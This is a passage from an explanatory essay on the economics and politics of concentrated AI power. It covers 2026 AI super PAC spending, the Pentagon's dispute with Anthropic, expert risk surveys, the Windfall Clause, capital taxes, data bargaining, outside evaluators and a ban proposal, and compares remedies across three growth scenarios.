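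Spreading AI widely to prevent concentration of power has its own dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technical progress to make biological weapons easier to develop, and note that a swarm of drones currently costs much less than protection against it. Suppose anyone with a certain AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.5% if five organisations have the system, and about 63% if 1,000 people do. Wide access may also help people defend themselves, which this calculation leaves out, but someone who fears misuse could reasonably prefer a few well-guarded owners.

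Concentrated power also need not become a permanent catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. People might hand important decisions to AI and still be able to take them back, replace the system or change the institutions around it. Their disempowerment would be permanent only if they lost all realistic ways of reversing it. The paper is about AI in general, but the same distinction applies to companies. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining before the courts broke it up.

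An AI-based regime might last longer mainly because its supporters wouldn't have to be people. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human supporters grow old and change their minds, whereas a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of one loyal system. This makes permanent rule more plausible than it was for the East India Company, but somebody would still have to gain control of such a regime first.

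### What AI money bought in 2026

The American midterm elections in November 2026 were an early test of whether AI companies and their investors can buy political influence. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. They spent $79 million of AI money across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

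The money came mainly from two opposing networks. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a national law that would override state AI laws. Its largest donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

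The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans either network supported in close races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

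A super PAC can make its record look better by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined this tactic at Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network whose approach the AI networks had copied. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks also avoided close races. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

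Safety groups had some success. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat, was one of the few AI-backed candidates to win a competitive race, and that Public First had spent $600,000 attacking his opponent. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that two groups campaigning for tighter control of AI targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But the Democrats won in a landslide, so many of those candidates may have lost for other reasons.

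Gage also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since people can care about AI and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. Voters did reject data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

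These results are good evidence that AI money can't easily buy an election when the public dislikes the industry and is paying attention. They are weaker evidence against Zingales's loop, because companies can also influence politics through lobbying and donations to safe incumbents, which get much less public attention. Legislators may also change their votes because they fear an expensive campaign against them, even if it never takes place.

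The industry was divided as well. Gage, using a different count, found that groups favouring tighter rules spent $44.4 million and groups favouring lighter ones spent $27.9 million. If one company owned the only AGI, nobody else in the industry could afford to oppose it on this scale. If that company made $83 billion a year in profit, it could match the whole $79 million with less than 0.1% of that. Spending more wouldn't necessarily have changed the results, but a very rich company could afford to keep trying for decades.

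### What the Pentagon could do to Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, discussed earlier, shows how much pressure a government can put on an AI company without seizing its computers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, but the department later designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the restrictions cover the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

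One court ruled for Anthropic and another ruled against it, but the rulings don't directly conflict because they dealt with different designations. The appeals panel held that the department had enough reason to see Claude as a security risk in its systems. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably reconsider the panel's ruling, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

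This supports the view that governments, for now, still have more power than AI companies. The department cut Anthropic off from a whole area of business, and Anthropic could only challenge the decision in court. But losing the contract didn't force Anthropic to give in. The full $200 million equaled about one day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. As AI companies grow, refusing to buy from them will give governments less control over them, and governments may have to use stronger measures.

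The case also suggests that the government, and not only the company, could be a danger. Anthropic was refusing to supply tools for surveillance and automated force, which a small group would need to take power through the government. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If companies start agreeing to those demands, the government and its AI suppliers could end up protecting each other instead of checking each other's power. The government would have a reason to protect the profits of a company whose AI it depended on, and the company would have a reason to do what the government wanted.

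### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives some idea of how seriously specialists take these risks. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The organisers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

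| Rating of power centralisation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) |
| Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions | 11% |
| Experts naming it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5% |

Power centralisation ranked among the five most severe of the 24 risks in the study. Only weapons and cyberattacks appeared more often among the experts' greatest concerns. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

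The 18% estimate covers outcomes much milder than a company taking over the world. The study's definition of power centralisation included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a harm could count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, about 0.1% of world output. The catastrophic level also included a worldwide collapse of democracy, which most people would consider far worse, so two experts who gave the same probability may have been imagining very different events.

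The experts also chose which risks to rate based on their expertise, and some had put themselves forward for the study. People who specialise in a danger may well worry about it more than others do, and the organisers note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. The confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it measures how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts are right.

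The fall from 18% to 11% is useful mainly as a sign that the experts thought ordinary precautions would help but leave much of the danger in place. The organisers deliberately kept the description of these precautions short, so the experts didn't all have the same ones in mind. The survey also ended a year before the midterms, so it can't show whether the industry's poor midterm results would have reassured anyone.

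## What to do about ownership and gains under each view

Most proposals for sharing AGI's gains or restraining its owner suit one economic future better than others. For example, a promise to give away enormous profits does nothing if AGI turns out to be only moderately useful, and a monopoly can't be broken up if none exists. Nobody knows which future is coming, so a remedy is more attractive if it would also do some good in the futures it wasn't designed for.

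### Promising the profits in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a binding commitment, long before they are very rich, to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The share they give rises in brackets, like an income tax, based on their profits as a percentage of world output.

| Part of yearly profit, as a share of world output | In today's $110 trillion world economy | Share the company gives away |
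|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

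The clause would require a company to pay much only if it made very large profits. In today's economy, a company making $825 billion a year would owe about $7 billion. In the competitive future that Goldstein and Salib imagine, none of the four AI companies would owe anything. This is partly reasonable, since customers would already have most of the gain, but the clause would not help workers who had lost their jobs.

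Directors can agree to the clause because courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. For a company with a 1% chance of earning the profits in the example, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. That argument is weaker now. At a 10% discount rate, a company with a 10% chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting in ten years, would be giving up about $190 billion, which would be much harder to explain to stockholders.

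A company that did become this rich would also have a huge incentive to escape the clause. In a 2020 critique published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher imagines a company with profits of $11 trillion spending up to $10 trillion on lawyers to get out of a contract that cost $10 million to draft. He doubted that courts had ever handled a case where one side outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one. His $10 trillion is too high for the schedule above, under which the company would owe about $2 trillion in today's economy, but that is still 200,000 times the drafting budget. One reader replied that extra lawyers eventually stop helping, which is probably true in court, though the company could also lobby to change the law.

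The promise may be hard to enforce in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, argues that if a company broke its promise before the windfall arrived, an English judge might dismiss the lost money as "remote speculation". The company could also sell its technology to a buyer who had never signed the clause. If a company that broke its promise still had a 70% chance of having to pay the $488 billion, it would save about $146 billion on average, before legal fees. OpenAI dropped its profit cap, a similar promise, before the cap had sent the nonprofit any money.

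*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It adds the clause to a model of an AI race and finds that companies would still want to keep an early pledge after learning how capable their rivals were. But the temptation to break the pledge is probably greatest after the race, when the winner has to pay. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that the clause would mainly benefit managers and give them more power, which could make racing worse. Whether this happens depends on who distributes the money, which O'Keefe and colleagues left open.

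Giving away shares instead of promising cash would help. It could also stop investors from avoiding companies that sign, according to the longer report quoted in *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, because new investors could get preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall. But every new round of investors could then be paid before the public. Ordinary shares that a charity already owns, like the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, are safer than either kind of promise.

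### Taxes and shares in the machines

Governments can tax a company without its consent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes may be better than their clause, but think a few companies are easier to persuade than a political majority. They also point out that a company could send its windfall to people abroad whose own governments can't tax the company.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare the main policies in one model. Production requires both physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Neither is much use without the other, so most of the income eventually goes to whichever is scarce.

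If some essential tasks still need people, workers keep a lasting share of income, and inequality may rise for a while and then fall back. If AI can do every essential task, the share going to owners of physical capital approaches 100%. In both cases, the share earned by AI software shrinks towards zero because software is easy to copy.

This greatly affects what governments should tax. The table applies the model's logic to an invented economy of ten people, where one person owns everything. The machines earn $95 and the AI software earns $5.

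| Policy | Owner's income | Income of each other person | Share of machines the owner holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | 100% |
| 40% tax on AI software, shared equally | $98.20 | $0.20 | 100% |
| 40% tax on machine income, shared equally | $65.80 | $3.80 | 100% |
| Everyone gets an equal claim on 40% of the machines | $65.80 | $3.80 | 64% |

The last policy, universal basic capital, produces the same incomes as the tax on machines, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to last longer. An owner who pays the tax still has an incentive to hide income, move machines abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Under universal basic capital, people own part of the machines, so they automatically receive more as the machines multiply. However, they mustn't be able to sell their claims, or ownership would become concentrated again.

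The effect of a universal basic income depends on which tax pays for it. A consumption tax doesn't discourage investment, but it reduces inequality less than a tax on capital does and could fail if AI used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax on it, but natural resources earn only a small share of today's income. Growiec and colleagues also discuss selling permits to build computers and robots and sharing the proceeds among citizens. Companies would pay before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to evade.

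The model is weakest in its treatment of AI companies, because it assumes that income roughly follows what each input contributes and leaves out market power. A company with the only AGI could charge far more than its software costs to run, and a tax on AI use might then raise a lot of money. The model also predicts the direction of changes but not their size, so it can't be used to work out what tax rate would be enough.

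Most of these policies work better if countries cooperate. A country with few chips and no leading AI company can't easily tax the profits that foreign companies earn from its citizens. One proposal is to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country, which are harder to move than a headquarters.

A public fund's income would also rise or fall with AGI's economic size. If Anthropic made the $75 billion a year that would roughly justify its offering price, a fund with a 20% stake would get $15 billion, or about $44 per American. If machines earned $30 trillion a year, as much as the American economy produces now, a 20% stake in them would pay more than $17,000 per American. The fund would need to get its shares before everyone could see that AGI was coming and the price rose. Most economists in Karger and colleagues' survey didn't support a basic income, but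 they weren't expecting growth like this.

### Competition and bargaining over data

Competition law spreads gains through lower prices. In the earlier example where AI does a tenth of the world's paid work, lower prices could save employers about $5 trillion a year. Authorities can block mergers, stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, or make a dominant company sell its rivals access.

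However, in the racing model, adding developers usually made disaster more likely. Competition law can also discourage rivals from slowing down together, since an agreement to delay new models may look like an illegal agreement to restrict supply. Governments could exempt real safety agreements, though companies might abuse the exemption to keep prices high. Encouraging competition in selling AI would probably be safer than encouraging it in building the most powerful models. For example, a regulator could require a leading developer to license its model to several sellers at a controlled price, which would add competitors without adding another team to the race.

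Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want to give more bargaining power to the people whose work AI companies train on. They propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others pool the rights to their work and negotiate payment and permitted uses together. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale.

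Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 newspapers. Losing one might reduce the model's value by $1,000, while losing all of them would reduce it by $100 million. If each newspaper bargains alone, they can get at most $1 million in total, but if they bargain together, they can ask for up to $100 million.

Competitors who set prices together often break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create legal safe harbours for these groups. They doubt that regulation would be enough without bargaining, because AI companies have so much political influence. They also doubt that open models would solve the problem, since the best models may stay closed and profiting from open ones takes capital.

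Data bargaining may become a weaker remedy as AI improves. Developers already train models on problems with checkable answers, and AI that did its own research might need much less new human writing. Bargaining is therefore most promising while human work is still scarce and valuable. Groups that want a lasting share of AGI's gains should probably ask for company stock while they still have something to withhold.

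### Outside oversight

Sharing AGI's profits doesn't make it safe or show outsiders what its owner is doing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

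The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei said it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the deadlines that the White House announced in December:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
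|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is any good. The companies choose their own auditors, who may want to keep the work.

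Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices and has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's conclusions.

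METR's November report shows how much the power to redact matters. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since details of its computing and training would help competitors, but readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Letting a government agency see the unredacted report would help without giving rivals the information.

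OpenAI announced similar agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI released a dangerous model in the meantime.

### Public ownership and prohibition

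Some critics want to change the economic system in which companies build AGI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that a society devoted to endless growth is likely to build AI that pursues growth in ways that harm people. They would treat AI as a commons, meaning a resource that people govern together, and favour tools over autonomous agents. They would also cap the use of natural resources, because more efficient factories tend to produce more instead of using less. For them, explosive growth would be dangerous in itself, so sharing out the gains would not be enough.

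The American government could also buy the companies. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Buying Anthropic too, at its offering price, would bring the total to about a tenth of annual American GDP. The purchase would be a bargain if AGI multiplied the economy, but a bad investment if competition kept profits low. Public ownership would carry the risk of government misuse discussed earlier.

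A minority stake would be cheaper. An unsigned Puresource News article, a rather weak source, says Trump has shown interest in discussing government stakes in major AI companies. If the government owned non-voting shares, the public could receive some of the profits without officials controlling the models. But the government would lose money whenever its own regulators held back a profitable release.

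Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prevent anyone from owning the most powerful AI. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress hasn't passed the bill. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

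A ban would end the race if every country enforced it, but a ban only in the United States could leave foreign developers ahead. A ban's economic cost depends on how much growth AGI would bring. In a $30 trillion economy, giving up one percentage point of growth costs $300 billion in the first year, and giving up 28 points costs $8.4 trillion. Someone who expects very fast growth would therefore need to see much greater danger to justify a ban, although the danger may also be greater if growth is that fast.

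### How each remedy would do in three futures

The table compares the remedies under moderate growth, fast growth with the gains spread by competition or broad ownership, and fast growth with most of the gains kept by a few owners. Capital taxes, public shareholdings and model evaluations are useful in every case, though none is sufficient alone. The first two bring in more money as owners get richer, and evaluators can find dangerous models however fast the economy grows.

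| Remedy | Moderate growth | Fast growth, gains widely spread | Fast growth, gains held by few | Useful in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Pays nothing | Pays little or nothing | Could pay a lot, if the company keeps its promise | No |
| Capital tax, shared equally | Raises modest sums | Supports people who lose their wages | Could share enormous gains, if owners can't avoid it | Yes |
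| Public fund or universal basic capital | Pays a small dividend | Keeps ownership broad | Shares the gains, if it gets its stake early | Yes |
| Tax on AI use | Raises some money at first | Raises little as AI gets cheap | Works only if AI sellers can keep prices high | No |
| Competition law | Lowers prices | Helps keep the gains spread | May come too late, and may worsen racing | No |
| Bargaining over data | Pays people whose work AI needs | Weakens if AI needs less human work | Weakens for the same reason | No |
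| Independent evaluators | Can reveal dangerous models | Can do the same, with more companies to check | Can also reveal what a powerful owner is doing | Yes, if companies can't hide the main evidence |
| Public ownership | Risks overpaying | Adds little | Moves the gains and the power to the government | No |
| Ban on superintelligence | Costs little growth | Gives up large benefits | Prevents the concentration, if other countries join | Only if the danger is great enough |
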